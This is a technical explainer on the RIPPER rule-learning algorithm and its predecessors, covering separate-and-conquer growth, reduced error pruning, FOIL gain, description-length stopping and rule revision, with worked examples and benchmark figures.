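# RIPPER and other interpretable rule learners: how they work and when they match neural networks

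## If-then rules and the problem RIPPER was built to solve

RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction) is a machine-learning algorithm that learns short if-then rules from examples whose answers are already known. William Cohen, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced it in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995). It works on tabular data, which has rows and named columns. A person can check its rules line by line, whereas a neural network trained on the same table stores what it has learned as numerical weights. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes RIPPER as one of the most widely used interpretable classifiers and a primary baseline for rule learning. The main question about such methods is how much accuracy, if any, is lost by keeping the rules readable.

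### Reading a rule list

Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, works with a table of 18 people. It records each person's education, marital status and sex, whether they have children, and which type of car they drive: mini, sports or family. Three lines summarise it almost perfectly:

1. If sex = male and children = no, then car = sports.
2. If sex = male and children = yes and marital status = married, then car = family.
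3. Otherwise, car = mini.

A new person who is a single man with secondary education and no children matches line 1, so the list correctly predicts that he drives a sports car. Another single man has primary education and children. Line 1 fails because he has children, and line 2 fails because he is single. That leaves line 3, which predicts a mini, but he drives a family car.

A *condition* is a single test on one attribute, such as sex = male. A *rule* joins conditions with "and" and predicts a class, here a type of car, when all of them hold. The examples that satisfy all of a rule's conditions are its *coverage*. Line 1 covers five of the 18 people, four with sports cars and one with a mini, so for the class "sports" it covers p = 4 positive examples and n = 1 negative example. Line 3 has no conditions and gives the *default class*, the prediction for anyone whom no rule covers.

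Together the lines form a *rule list*. The user tries them in order, and the first that applies decides. This order allows shorter rules. Every man who gets past line 1 has children, so the condition children = yes could be removed from line 2 without changing any prediction. Read alone, though, the shortened line would assign a family car to every married man, with or without children. A *rule set* consists of several rules for one class, joined by "or" (a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF), and their order makes no difference. RIPPER's output is a rule list in general, but when there are only two classes, all its rules predict the same class, so their order doesn't matter. For that reason, the medical experts in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* could judge each of seven learned rules on its own.

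The 18 people are the *training set*, the data the program learns from. The list classifies 17 of them correctly, but this overstates how well it would do on new people. A program that wrote one rule per person, copying out all of that person's attributes, would score 100% on the same data but be useless for anyone new. Researchers therefore hold back a *test set* that isn't used for learning. In the car example it contains six people, and the list classifies five correctly. Its *error rate*, the share of wrong predictions, is about 6% on the training set and 17% on the test set. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but holding back more would leave too little data for learning. *Cross-validation* is the usual compromise. Researchers divide the data into parts, typically ten, learn from nine and test on the tenth, repeat until each part has served once as the test set, and average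 the results.

### One rule at a time

Most rule learners, RIPPER among them, follow a strategy called *separate-and-conquer*: learn one rule, remove the examples it covers, and repeat on the rest. For a single class, whose members count as positive examples and everything else as negative, it looks like this:

```
rules = empty list
while positive examples remain:
    rule = a rule with no conditions      (covers everything)
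    while rule covers negative examples:
        add the condition that looks best
    add rule to rules
    remove the examples that rule covers
return rules
```

Suppose the target is "family". The rule with no conditions covers all 18 people, two of whom drive family cars. Adding children = yes leaves eight people, adding marital status = married leaves four, and adding sex = male leaves the two family-car drivers. No positive examples remain uncovered, so the loop ends after one rule. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever condition looks best at the moment and does not go back. In the second step, education = primary would have scored as well as marital status = married by one common measure, because either condition leaves a group in which half the people drive family cars. Choosing education = primary would have produced a rule covering a single person.

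For tables with several classes, Cohen's method starts with the rarest class, learns rules that separate it from all the others, removes the examples those rules cover, and moves on to the next rarest. The most common class gets no rules and becomes the default. On the car table, the method learns rules for family first, then sports, and mini is the default.

Decision trees, the older and better-known relatives of rule learners, use *divide-and-conquer*. The learner picks one test, splits the data by the outcome, and repeats the process inside each part. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is an if-then rule, but every path has to begin with the same test, which can force the tree to repeat other tests. For example, two rules are enough to express "(a and b) or (c and d)", but a tree that tests a first has to include the tests on c and d twice, once where a is false and again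 where a is true but b is false.

In *Combining Divide-and-Conquer and Separate-and-Conquer for Efficient and Effective Rule Induction*, Boström and Asker give an example in which three rules suffice but divide-and-conquer needs seven, because one of the three has to appear in five versions. They also compared the strategies on 21 learning problems, and divide-and-conquer produced more rules on all but one, a grammar-learning task in which this kind of repetition does not arise. Separate-and-conquer's smaller rule sets take more computing time to learn, because the number of checks of a rule against an example grows with the square of the number of examples, rather than linearly as it does under divide-and-conquer.

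### What wrong labels do to a rule learner

The loop above stops only when its rules cover every positive example and no negative one. That is a bad goal on real data, which contain errors. The car list gets one training example wrong, a married man with a university education and no children who drives a mini. To exclude him, a learner whose conditions all have the form "attribute = value" must replace line 1, the only rule for sports cars, with three longer rules for childless men: one for those who are single, one for those with primary education and one for those with secondary education. He may be a real exception, or somebody may have typed in the wrong car, and eighteen rows are too few to tell which.

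Fürnkranz (1997) explains in *Pruning Algorithms for Rule Learning* that mislabeled training examples harm a rule learner in two ways. The learner adds conditions to a rule to exclude a positive example mislabeled as negative, and it adds a whole rule to cover a negative example mislabeled as positive. The resulting rules fit accidents of the training set and predict new cases poorly, which is called overfitting.

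One remedy is to stop early. CN2, which Clark and Niblett designed for noisy data in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, can apply a statistical test and discard any rule whose mix of classes could easily have arisen by chance. The alternative is to let the learner overfit and then prune, which means deleting conditions and rules based on how they perform on fresh data. The learner builds the rules from a *growing set*, usually two thirds of the training data, and uses the remaining third, the *pruning set*, to decide what to delete. A condition that served only to exclude one mislabelled person in the growing set has no such person to exclude in the pruning set. Deleting it doesn't raise the error there, and often lowers it because the condition was also excluding correct cases. Conditions that capture a real pattern help on both sets. Because the pruning set is part of the training data, an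 unbiased estimate of the error rate needs a separate test set.

### Reduced error pruning and the fourth power

Researchers adapted *reduced error pruning* (REP) from decision trees to rules around 1990. The learner first grows a complete, overfitted rule set on the growing set. It then tries every available simplification, typically deleting one condition or one entire rule, and measures the error of each simplified rule set on the pruning set. It makes the deletion that reduces the error most, then repeats the search on the resulting rule set. It stops when every remaining deletion would increase the error.

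Pruning can improve accuracy substantially. Fürnkranz tested it on a chess problem that was then a standard benchmark. The task was to decide, from the squares of a white king, a white rook and a black king, whether the position is illegal with white to move. He reversed 10% of the training labels and tested the rules on correctly labelled positions. With 1,000 training examples, pruning raised the accuracy of the overfitted rules from 85.7% to 98.0%.

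The trouble is time. Cohen (1993), in *Efficient Pruning Methods for Separate-and-Conquer Rule Learning Systems*, showed that on noisy data the running time of REP grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, n. The argument assumes that a fixed share of the labels is random and that each wrongly labelled example needs a rule of its own. It then goes as follows:

- The overfitted rule set contains a number of rules proportional to n, so each round of pruning has about n candidate deletions to compare.
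- Testing one candidate means running the pruning set, also proportional to n, through the rules. An example that ends up classified as negative has to fail every one of the roughly n rules, so a single test costs about n² checks.
- The correct rule set has a fixed size however many examples there are. Pruning must therefore get rid of nearly all the n rules, which takes about n rounds.

Multiplying n candidates by n² checks by n rounds gives n⁴, so doubling the data multiplies the work by 16. In the chess experiments, going from 500 to 1,000 examples raised REP's pruning time from 1,578 to 23,125 seconds, a factor of almost 15. Growing the overfitted rules is also slow, taking time on the order of n² log n, so a faster pruning method alone could not solve the problem. Cohen's alternative, Grow, starts with an empty rule set and adds rules chosen from the overfitted ones and shortened versions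 of them. It cut the pruning time on the 1,000 chess examples to 807 seconds, but growing the overfitted rules beforehand still took 2,130 seconds.

REP also has a flaw that faster computers would not fix. Cutting a branch from a decision tree does not change the neighbouring branches. In a rule learner, deleting a condition makes a rule cover more examples, including some that the learner had already used to choose the conditions of later rules. REP can delete conditions but cannot choose different ones, so, as Fürnkranz points out in *A Tight Integration of Pruning and Learning*, it has to keep those later rules even if better ones are available for the examples that remain.

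### IREP: prune each rule at once

Fürnkranz and Widmer (1994), in *Incremental Reduced Error Pruning*, dealt with both problems by changing when the pruning happens. Their algorithm, IREP, prunes each rule as soon as it is complete, before learning the next:

```
rules = empty list
while positive examples remain:
    split the remaining examples at random into
        a growing set (2/3) and a pruning set (1/3)
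    grow one rule on the growing set
    shorten it as long as that helps on the pruning set
    if the shortened rule does too badly on the pruning set:
        return rules
    add the rule to rules
    remove all examples it covers, positive and negative
return rules
```

The next rule now starts from the examples that the *pruned* rule does not cover, so the mismatch between early and late rules disappears. IREP also never builds the large overfitted rule set. When the labels are pure noise, the pruning set will probably not support the first rule, so IREP stops there, while REP is at its slowest on such data. If IREP stops once it has found a correct rule set of fixed size, its running time grows as n log² n, only a little faster than the number of examples, n.

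These figures come from Fürnkranz's chess experiments, with 10% of the training labels reversed. Times are in seconds on workstations of the time, and REP's total time is the sum of the first two time columns.

| Training examples | Overfitting | REP's pruning | IREP, total | REP accuracy | IREP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| 250 | 91 | 105 | 17 | 96.3% | 98.3% |
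| 500 | 457 | 1,578 | 46 | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| 750 | 1,143 | 7,309 | 84 | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,130 | 23,125 | 115 | 98.0% | 99.6% |

On a chess problem with 1,000 examples, REP took seven hours and IREP took less than two minutes. Cohen reports that on 18 of 20 benchmark problems, IREP finished faster than REP's initial step of overfitting the data.

The rules were readable too. *A Comparison of Pruning Methods for Relational Concept Learning* (Fürnkranz, 1994) lists the four rules that IREP consistently recovered from the noisy chess data. A position is illegal if the rook shares a row with the black king, if the rook shares a file with the black king, if the two kings are adjacent, or if the white king and the rook occupy the same square. These rules are 99.57% correct and fail only when the white king stands between the rook and the black king and blocks the check. FOIL, a well-known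 learner that relies on stopping early, produced more than 20 rules from the same 1,000 examples, and Fürnkranz called them incomprehensible.

With 100 examples, IREP did clearly worse than REP, as the first row of the table shows. Fürnkranz and Widmer advised against using IREP for domains "which require a very specific concept description". Tic-tac-toe is one such domain, because each correct rule covers only a few training examples, and IREP did worse there than the slower methods. The main reason is the stopping test. A rule that covers six examples in the training data will cover about two in the pruning set, so an unlucky split or one wrong label can make a good rule look worthless. IREP then discards the rule and stops looking for others.

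Cohen tried to replicate these results on a wider range of data and compared IREP with more mature systems, chiefly C4.5rules, a program by Ross Quinlan that converts a decision tree into rules and then simplifies them. He confirmed that IREP was fast. On an artificial problem with 500,000 noisy examples, it needed about seven minutes of computing time, while C4.5rules would have needed 79 years, extrapolating from smaller samples. But IREP was less accurate than C4.5rules on 23 of 37 benchmark problems and more accurate on only 11, and it made about 13% more errors on average, excluding one extreme case. Cohen developed RIPPER to try to close that gap without losing the speed. It keeps IREP's loop but changes how the algorithm scores a rule during pruning and when it stops, and adds a final revision of the finished rules.

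## How a single rule is grown and pruned

Like IREP, RIPPER grows and prunes each rule on a new random split of the examples that earlier rules don't cover. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different rules, so Cohen averaged his IREP results over ten runs. Weka's free version of RIPPER lets users set the random seed (*Class JRip*), and using the same seed on the same data reproduces the rules.

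### The conditions on offer

At each step the learner tries every condition that the table allows. For a column with named values, such as colour, it tries one condition per value (colour = red, colour = blue and so on). For a column of numbers, it tries "at most v" and "at least v" for every value v in the training data, so a column with 50 different ages supplies 100 conditions. Trying the ages in between would add nothing. If nobody in the data is between 42 and 45, "at most 43" selects the same people as "at most 42". A rule can test the same column twice, so it can select a range by combining "age at least 40" with "age at most 60".

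When an example is missing the value that a condition tests, Cohen's program treats the condition as failed. This pushes the learner towards conditions that the positive examples are known to satisfy.

### FOIL gain

To compare the candidates, RIPPER uses a score from FOIL, the learner whose rules for the noisy chess data were so hard to read. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, derived it from information theory. Suppose a rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples. Signalling that one of them is positive takes −log₂(p₀/(p₀+n₀)) bits of information. That is 2 bits if a quarter of the covered examples are positive, 1 bit if half are, and nothing if all are. A new condition leaves p₁ positives and n₁ negatives. Its gain is the number of bits it saves per positive example, multiplied by the number of positives that remain:

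gain = p₁ × (log₂(p₁/(p₁+n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀+n₀)))

The gain is small if the condition hardly changes the share of positives or keeps only a few of them, and negative if it lowers the share. The formula is still in use. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that uses it to learn rules for telling compromised accounts from legitimate ones.

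Take a table with 90 positive and 210 negative examples. If the split keeps the classes in proportion, the growing set has 60 positives and 140 negatives, and the pruning set has 30 and 70. The rule with no conditions covers the whole growing set, of which 30% is positive, so the signal takes 1.74 bits. Condition A covers 40 positives and 20 negatives. The signal now takes only 0.58 bits, a saving of 1.15 bits for each of 40 positives, and the gain is about 46.1. Condition B covers 15 positives and no negatives. It saves the full 1.74 bits, but for only 15 examples, and its gain is about 26.1. RIPPER chooses A. It then needs two more conditions, C and D, to get rid of the remaining negatives:

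| Rule | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Share positive | Gain from the last condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 60 | 140 | 30% | |
| A | 40 | 20 | 67% | 46.1 |
| A and C | 30 | 2 | 94% | 14.8 |
| A and C and D | 22 | 0 | 100% | 2.0 |

A score based on purity alone would have chosen B. In *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz and Flach describe the multiplier p₁ as a bias towards general rules. Without it, a rule that copied one positive example's attributes would get a perfect score. With the multiplier, a condition that excludes every negative must keep at least 27 positives to beat A.

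Fürnkranz and Flach also distinguish between a finished rule, which should classify new cases correctly, and an unfinished one, which needs only to be a good starting point. Condition A is wrong about a third of the examples it covers, but later conditions can remove those errors. Condition B already covers only positives, but stopping there would leave 45 of the 60 positives for other rules to cover.

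The same paper gives a rough formula for how the gain weighs positives against negatives. Let c be the share of positives before the learner adds a condition. For conditions that raise this share, the gain is approximately proportional to

(1 − c) × p₁ − c × n₁

The approximation is good when c is near 1 and poor when c is near 0, but it shows how the relative weight of positives and negatives changes as a rule grows. At the start of the example, c is 0.3, so each positive kept counts for 0.7 and each negative for 0.3. Once A and C are in the rule, c is 0.94, and one negative outweighs 15 positives. This is why condition D still has a positive gain even though it loses eight positives to exclude two negatives. If those two negatives are mislabeled people, D makes the rule worse, and the learner can't detect this from the growing set.

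### Pruning from the end

RIPPER now scores the full rule and its shortened versions by (p−n)/(p+n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the pruning set that each version covers. The score runs from −1, when all the covered examples are negative, to 1, when all are positive. The table also gives the score IREP would use.

| Rule | p | n | RIPPER: (p−n)/(p+n) | IREP: (p+(N−n))/(P+N) |
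|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C and D | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A and C | 15 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| A | 20 | 11 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| No conditions | 30 | 70 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

RIPPER deletes D because, on the new data, D excluded six positives and no negatives. It keeps C because without C the rule would cover five more positives but also ten more negatives. The finished rule, "A and C", covers 45 positives and 3 negatives in the two sets together. RIPPER removes all 48 examples and splits the remaining 252 again for the next rule.

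The program may delete only conditions at the end of the rule, so it can remove D, or C and D together, but not A alone or C alone. This makes sense partly because later conditions rest on less evidence. The learner chose A using 200 examples, C using 60 and D using 32, two of which were negative. The restriction also keeps pruning fast. One pass over the pruning set is enough because the first condition that an example fails determines which shortened versions of the rule cover it.

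Pruning only from the end of a rule can't remove a useless condition near the front without also removing any useful conditions after it. Fürnkranz's own version of IREP avoids this by trying to delete each condition in turn, and repeating the search after each deletion. For a rule with k conditions, that takes up to about k² tests instead of k. Deleting several conditions at once helps when removing the last condition lowers the score but removing the last two raises it. A program that removes only the last condition each time would stop before trying the second deletion.

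### Two ways to score a shortened rule

IREP's measure is (p+(N−n))/(P+N), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives in the pruning set, and p and n are the numbers of each that the rule covers. This is the rule's accuracy as a complete classifier, since it correctly classifies the p positives it covers and the N−n negatives it leaves out. Fürnkranz chose it to allow a fair comparison with REP, which also pruned by accuracy. P and N are the same for every version of a rule, so the measure ranks the versions by p−n.

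In the example, both measures rank "A and C" first but differ on what comes second. IREP's measure ranks "A" alone slightly above the full rule, even though "A" is wrong about 11 of the 31 examples it covers and the full rule is wrong about one in ten.

Cohen gives a more extreme example. One rule covers 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and another covers 1,000 positives and one negative. The difference p−n is 1,000 for the first and 999 for the second, so IREP keeps the first rule, even though it is wrong a third of the time. RIPPER's measure is 0.33 for the first and 0.998 for the second, so RIPPER keeps the second.

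Ranking by p−n would be reasonable for a rule used alone, but a separate-and-conquer learner keeps adding rules. Later rules can still cover the 1,000 positives that the more careful rule misses, but they cannot correct an earlier rule that classifies a negative example as positive. The learner should therefore penalize a rule more for covering negatives than for missing positives.

RIPPER's measure, (p−n)/(p+n), equals twice the *precision* minus 1, where precision is p/(p+n), the share of positives among the covered examples. The two measures therefore always rank rules in the same order, which is why Fürnkranz and Flach classify them as equivalent.

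### Errors that more data did not cure

Cohen found two problems on which IREP did not improve with more data, even though the labels were correct and its rules could express the right answer. On the chess problem, its error rate was 0.6% with 100 examples and still 0.6% with 100,000, while C4.5rules learned a perfect set of rules from 5,000. On an artificial problem, where an example is positive if it satisfies "a and b", "a and c" or "a and d and e", IREP's error rate stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000.

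Cohen traced both failures to the pruning measure, and a short calculation supports this for the artificial problem. If each of the five attributes is true for half the examples, independently of the others, there are 32 equally common combinations, and a is true in 16 of them. Of these 16, 13 are positive. The other 3, in which b and c are false and d and e are not both true, are negative. IREP first grows the rule "a and b" (or the equally good "a and c"), which covers 8 positive combinations and no negative ones, so p−n is 8. Shortening the rule to "a" makes it cover 13 positive and 3 negative combinations, which raises p−n to 10.

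IREP therefore deletes b. The rule "a" covers every positive example, so none remain for further rules to learn from, and it misclassifies 3 in 32 combinations, or 9.4%. More data make the wrong deletion more certain, because the counts move closer to these proportions. RIPPER's measure scores "a and b" at 1 and "a" at 0.625, so RIPPER keeps b.

Something similar probably happens in chess, where the four rules that IREP finds make errors only when the white king blocks the rook's check. A condition that excludes those rare positions usually excludes many illegal positions too, which lowers p−n.

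IREP\*, Cohen's intermediate version with the new measure and a new test for when to stop adding rules, solved both problems. The measure alone does not explain all of the improvement. Fürnkranz and Widmer had already tried IREP2, a variant that prunes by precision and therefore ranks rules exactly as RIPPER does, and found it generally less accurate than IREP. Cohen found the same when he ran IREP and IREP2 with the same stopping test, so that they differed only in the pruning measure. Leaving out one data set about mushrooms, IREP2 made on average 15% more errors than C4.5rules, and IREP made 13% more.

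On the mushroom data, however, IREP had an error rate of 3.1%, against 0.2% for C4.5rules. IREP2 seems to have closed that gap, because including the mushroom data hardly changed its average. Pruning by precision thus prevented the worst failures but did not improve typical results until Cohen also changed the stopping test. A likely reason is that precision favours narrower rules, which the old stopping test often rejected by mistake.

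### Where greedy growth goes wrong

FOIL gain scores one condition at a time, so it cannot detect conditions that are useful only in combination. The standard example is *exclusive-or*, where an example is positive if exactly one of two attributes, a and b, is true. Suppose a growing set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and each combination of a and b is equally common. The condition "a is true" covers 50 positives and 50 negatives. The share of positives is still one half, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero for "a is false" and for both conditions on b. An irrelevant attribute that happens to be true for 55 positives and 45 negatives has a gain of 7.6, so RIPPER adds it to the rule.

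If a condition on *a* later gets into the rule by luck, the right condition on *b* will exclude every remaining negative example. Pruning still cannot remove the irrelevant condition at the front of the rule, because the useful conditions come after it. The rule makes correct predictions but covers only about half the examples it should.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives the first formal proof that greedily grown decision trees do badly on exclusive-or when the two relevant attributes are among many irrelevant ones. The proof is about trees, but rules have the same problem because neither relevant attribute shows an effect on its own.

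The search can also fail when candidate conditions tie on gain. Quinlan constructed a case with four objects, two of them positive, and three relations that each assign every object a value of true or false. A correct rule has to look up an object's value in the right relation and then check that it is true. The look-up alone excludes no objects, so all three relations have the same gain, but only one leads to a correct rule. FOIL picks the first relation, which is the wrong one, and fails.

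Quinlan called greedy search the system's "most glaring weakness" and suggested two remedies. One is *beam search*, which keeps the best few unfinished rules at each step instead of one and multiplies the work by the number it keeps. The other is to mark each point where two candidates are almost equal and return there if the search fails. RIPPER does neither while growing a rule, though it revises finished rules later.

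Exact search avoids these traps by guaranteeing the best rules under a stated criterion, but it takes much more computation. It is less clear how much better the resulting rules are. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) calls greedy search a limited heuristic but adds, citing work on decision trees, that greedy results are often optimal or close to it in cases where researchers can compute the optimum.

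When the pruning set is small, RIPPER can keep a condition on almost no evidence. If "A and C and D" in the worked example had covered one positive and no negatives in the pruning set, it would have scored a perfect 1, ahead of the 0.875 for "A and C", and RIPPER would have kept D because of a single example. The lecture slides *RIPPER* illustrate the same flaw with a rule that covers one example and gets it right, which beats a rule that is right 1,000 times out of 1,001.

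Weka's version replaces the measure with (p+1)/(p+n+2), as if every rule covered one extra positive case and one extra negative case. The rule with one correct case then scores 0.67, "A and C" scores 0.89, and the rule with 1,000 correct cases scores 0.998. A rule that covers nothing in the pruning set gets 0.5, whereas the original formula would divide by zero.

The opposite mistake is to delete a condition that the rule needs. Fürnkranz saw this with Top-Down Pruning, a related method that prunes a whole rule set at once. In one of ten runs with 250 chess positions, the rules were 98.42% correct before pruning. No example in the pruning set happened to support one of the conditions, so the program deleted it, and accuracy fell to 81.34%. The thesis *Pruning decision trees and lists* analyses why pruning methods for rule lists often delete too much and recommends statistical significance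 tests as a safeguard.

RIPPER has no such test, and it does worse on small data sets. With two rounds of rule revision, it averaged about 5% more errors than C4.5rules on Cohen's data sets of up to 150 examples and about 6% fewer on the larger ones.

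## How RIPPER decides when to stop and then revises its rules

After pruning a rule, a separate-and-conquer learner either adds it and looks for another, or stops. Stopping too early leaves many positive examples uncovered, while stopping too late fills the list with rules that fit noise.

Fürnkranz and Widmer's IREP stops when a rule's accuracy on the pruning examples it covers is lower than the accuracy of calling every example negative. In a table with 30% positives, calling every example negative is right 70% of the time, so a rule has to be right about at least 70% of the examples it covers. Cohen relaxed this test when he rebuilt IREP, so that his version stops only when a rule is wrong about more than half of the pruning examples it covers. With the stricter test, IREP made on average 71% more errors than C4.5rules, compared with 13% more under Cohen's test, again leaving out the mushroom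 data.

### Why the 50% test still stops too early

Cohen found that even the relaxed test often ended the search too soon on samples of moderate size, especially when the correct rule set had many rules that each covered few examples. IREP had already shown this weakness on tic-tac-toe.

Suppose a rule classifies 80% of new cases correctly and covers three examples in the pruning set. The test rejects it if two or three of them are negative, which happens about 10% of the time. For an equally good rule that covers 30 pruning examples, the probability of rejection is about 1 in 19,000.

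IREP stops at the first rejection, so each 10% risk is a risk of losing all the remaining rules as well as the rejected one. If a class needs ten of these small rules, the probability that all ten pass is 0.896 to the tenth power, or about one third. In the other two thirds of runs, IREP stops before it has found them all.

### Description length

RIPPER uses all the training examples to measure whether the whole rule set is improving. The measure comes from data compression. Suppose two people have the same table, but only the first has the column with the classes. To send that column to the second person in as few bits as possible, she can send a rule set and point out the examples it gets wrong, rather than send every entry. The *description length* of a rule set is the length of this message in bits.

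According to the *minimum description length principle*, the best rule set gives the shortest message, counting both the rules and the list of corrections for their errors. A rule that captures a real pattern removes many corrections and so saves more bits than it takes to state, while a rule that covers a single mislabelled person usually takes more bits to state than it saves.

Both parts of the message use the same formula. To point out k items in a list of n, when the receiver expects each item to be chosen with probability p, takes

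S(n, k, p) = k × log₂(1/p) + (n − k) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

To state a rule, the sender first gives its number of conditions, k, and then identifies which k of the n possible conditions it contains. The receiver knows k by then, so p = k/n. According to Xu's *Class RuleStats*, Weka's version of RIPPER counts one possible condition for each value of a column with named values and two ("at most" and "at least") for each value of a numeric column. A table with ten colours and 15 different ages therefore has 10 + 30 = 40 possible conditions.

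For a rule with two of these 40 conditions, p is 0.05. Each condition in the rule takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and each of the 38 others takes 0.074 bits:

S(40, 2, 0.05) = 2 × 4.32 + 38 × 0.074 ≈ 11.5 bits

Weka's code adds 1 bit for sending the number 2, which brings the total to 12.5 bits. RIPPER then halves this to 6.2 bits to allow for redundancy among the attributes. If a table contains both age and year of birth, for example, several different pairs of conditions select the same people, and naming one particular pair takes more information than the receiver needs. The number of bits needed for a rule rises slowly with the size of the table. With 2,000 possible conditions instead of 40, a rule with two conditions takes 11.9 bits.

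### Encoding the errors

A rule set can make two kinds of error. *False positives* are negative examples that a rule covers, and *false negatives* are positive examples that no rule covers. RIPPER encodes them by a method that Quinlan had just developed for C4.5rules. Cohen (1997), in *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, a patent application for RIPPER, gives the formulas. The message has three parts:

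1. The total number of errors, e. With T training examples, e can be anything from 0 to T, so this takes log₂(T + 1) bits.
2. The errors in the larger of two groups, the covered and the uncovered examples. The receiver expects half of all errors to be in this group. If the group has U examples and f of them are errors, this part takes S(U, f, e/(2U)) bits.
3. The errors in the smaller group. The receiver can work out their number, g, by subtracting f from e, so in a group of C examples this part takes S(C, g, g/C) bits.

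The assumption that the errors divide equally corrects a known problem. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (Quinlan, 1994) showed that a common way of applying description length can favour rules that predict poorly, and that a simple additional bias helps.

If a rule set covers 100 examples, leaves 100 uncovered and makes five errors in each group, identifying the errors takes 57 bits. If all ten errors are among the uncovered examples, and the receiver already knows this, it takes only 47. This code therefore favours rule sets that make only one kind of error, such as rules so narrow that they miss many positives. Under the newer method, the receiver expects five errors among the covered examples, so the sender needs 7 more bits to show that there are none. This reduces the advantage of one-sided errors from 10 bits to 3.

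Quinlan (1995), in *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, reports that the newer encoding has benefits similar to those of his earlier ad hoc penalty. The new encoding gave C4.5rules a small but useful improvement in accuracy across 25 real data sets.

### When RIPPER stops

The table of 90 positive and 210 negative examples from the previous section shows how the total changes as rules are added. The first rule, "A and C", covers 45 positives and 3 negatives. Suppose the second covers 25 of the remaining positives and 5 negatives, the third covers 3 positives and 2 negatives, and each rule has two of 40 possible conditions. The totals below are rounded after adding.

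| Rules | False negatives | False positives | Bits for errors | Bits for rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 303.8 | 0 | 303.8 |
| 1 | 45 | 3 | 207.0 | 6.2 | 213.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 144.2 | 12.5 | 156.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 138.9 | 18.7 | 157.6 |

The first two rules shorten the message by almost half. The third removes one error overall, but stating it takes slightly more bits than removing the error saves. The 50% test would have accepted this rule because it is right about three of the five examples it covers. A small rule can still shorten the message. If the third rule had covered four positives and no negatives, it would have saved about 8 bits.

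RIPPER stops adding rules when the total is more than 64 bits above the smallest total so far, or when no positive examples remain. This margin lets it continue past a poor rule to a better one, so a single unlucky split no longer ends the search. Cohen used 64 bits in all his experiments and did not derive the number. In the example, a rule that doesn't change the number of bits needed to encode the errors adds 6.2 bits to the total, so RIPPER could add ten such rules in a row and would stop at the eleventh.

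Because of this margin, the list can end with several rules that aren't worth keeping. RIPPER goes back through the list, starting with the last rule, and deletes every rule whose removal shortens the message. In the example, it would delete the third rule, bringing the message back to 156.6 bits.

When Weka's code tests the deletion of a rule, it assumes that no later rule covers any of the examples that the deleted rule covered. A later rule may cover some of them, so the estimate can be wrong when rules overlap. Xu copied this behavior from the original RIPPER program and describes it as bizarre.

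RIPPER also keeps the 50% test as a second reason to stop. The program listing in Cohen's patent application applies the test to all the remaining examples, about three times as many as in the pruning set, which makes the estimate less erratic. The estimate is also more favourable to the rule, because the learner chose the rule's conditions to fit two thirds of those examples.

### Revising the finished rules

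The algorithm described so far is IREP\*. Its remaining weakness is that it chooses the first rule before any others exist and never reconsiders it based on what they cover. RIPPER adds a revision step that Cohen designed to bring the result closer to that of ordinary reduced error pruning, which prunes a complete rule set.

```
rules = IREP*(examples)
repeat k times:
    for each rule, in the order in which RIPPER learned it:
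        split the remaining examples into a growing
            set and a pruning set
        replacement = new rule, grown from no conditions
        revision = old rule, with further conditions added
        prune both to minimise the errors of the whole set
        keep the old rule, the replacement or the revision,
            whichever gives the shortest description
        set aside the examples that the kept rule covers
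    learn rules for any positives that are still uncovered
    delete rules if that shortens the description
return rules
```

RIPPER builds the replacement using a new random split, so the rule can start with a different condition if the first split produced a poor one. The revision starts from the old rule and adds conditions to exclude the negatives it still covers. Pruning can then remove conditions from the end again, including some of the original ones.

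When RIPPER first learns a rule, it prunes by precision, because later rules can cover the positive examples that this one misses. During revision the other rules already exist, so RIPPER can prune both versions by counting the errors of the whole rule set.

Suppose deleting a condition from the first rule would make it cover four more positives and three more negatives in the pruning set. If no other rule covers any of these seven examples, the deletion corrects four errors and adds three, so it is worth making. If the second rule already covers the four positives, the deletion only adds three errors, so RIPPER keeps the condition.

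To choose among the old rule, the replacement and the revision, RIPPER inserts each into the rule set, deletes any rules that now lengthen the description, and compares the results. For example, if a replacement for rule 1 also covers nearly everything that rule 4 covered, rule 4 can be deleted, and the bits saved count in the replacement's favor. If there is a tie, the listing in Cohen's patent application keeps the old rule.

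Revision changes only one rule at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing two rules together. It also grows new rules with the same greedy search as before. If neither of two conditions has any gain alone, as in the exclusive-or problem, growing the rule again will find the pair only by luck.

*RIPPERk* is RIPPER with k rounds of revision, and RIPPER without a number has one round. *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022) gives two as the typical setting. A second round can help because the first may have changed the later rules and added new ones, so the earlier rules are now part of a different rule set.

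Revising the rules can raise or lower their accuracy. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) compares RIPPER with no revision and with two rounds on several data sets. On the Waveform data set, two rounds raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.6% and tripled the running time from 0.48 to 1.49 seconds. On the German credit data set, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.1% and the running time rose from 0.08 to 0.13 seconds.

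### More than two classes

With several classes, RIPPER runs this whole procedure, including revision, for each class in turn, starting with the rarest. The most common class gets no rules and serves as the default. If the training data contain 20 patients with disease A, 80 with disease B and 200 healthy people, RIPPER learns rules for A, then for B, and classifies anyone who matches no rule as healthy. If it worked in the opposite order, anyone who matched no rule would be diagnosed with A, the rarest class.

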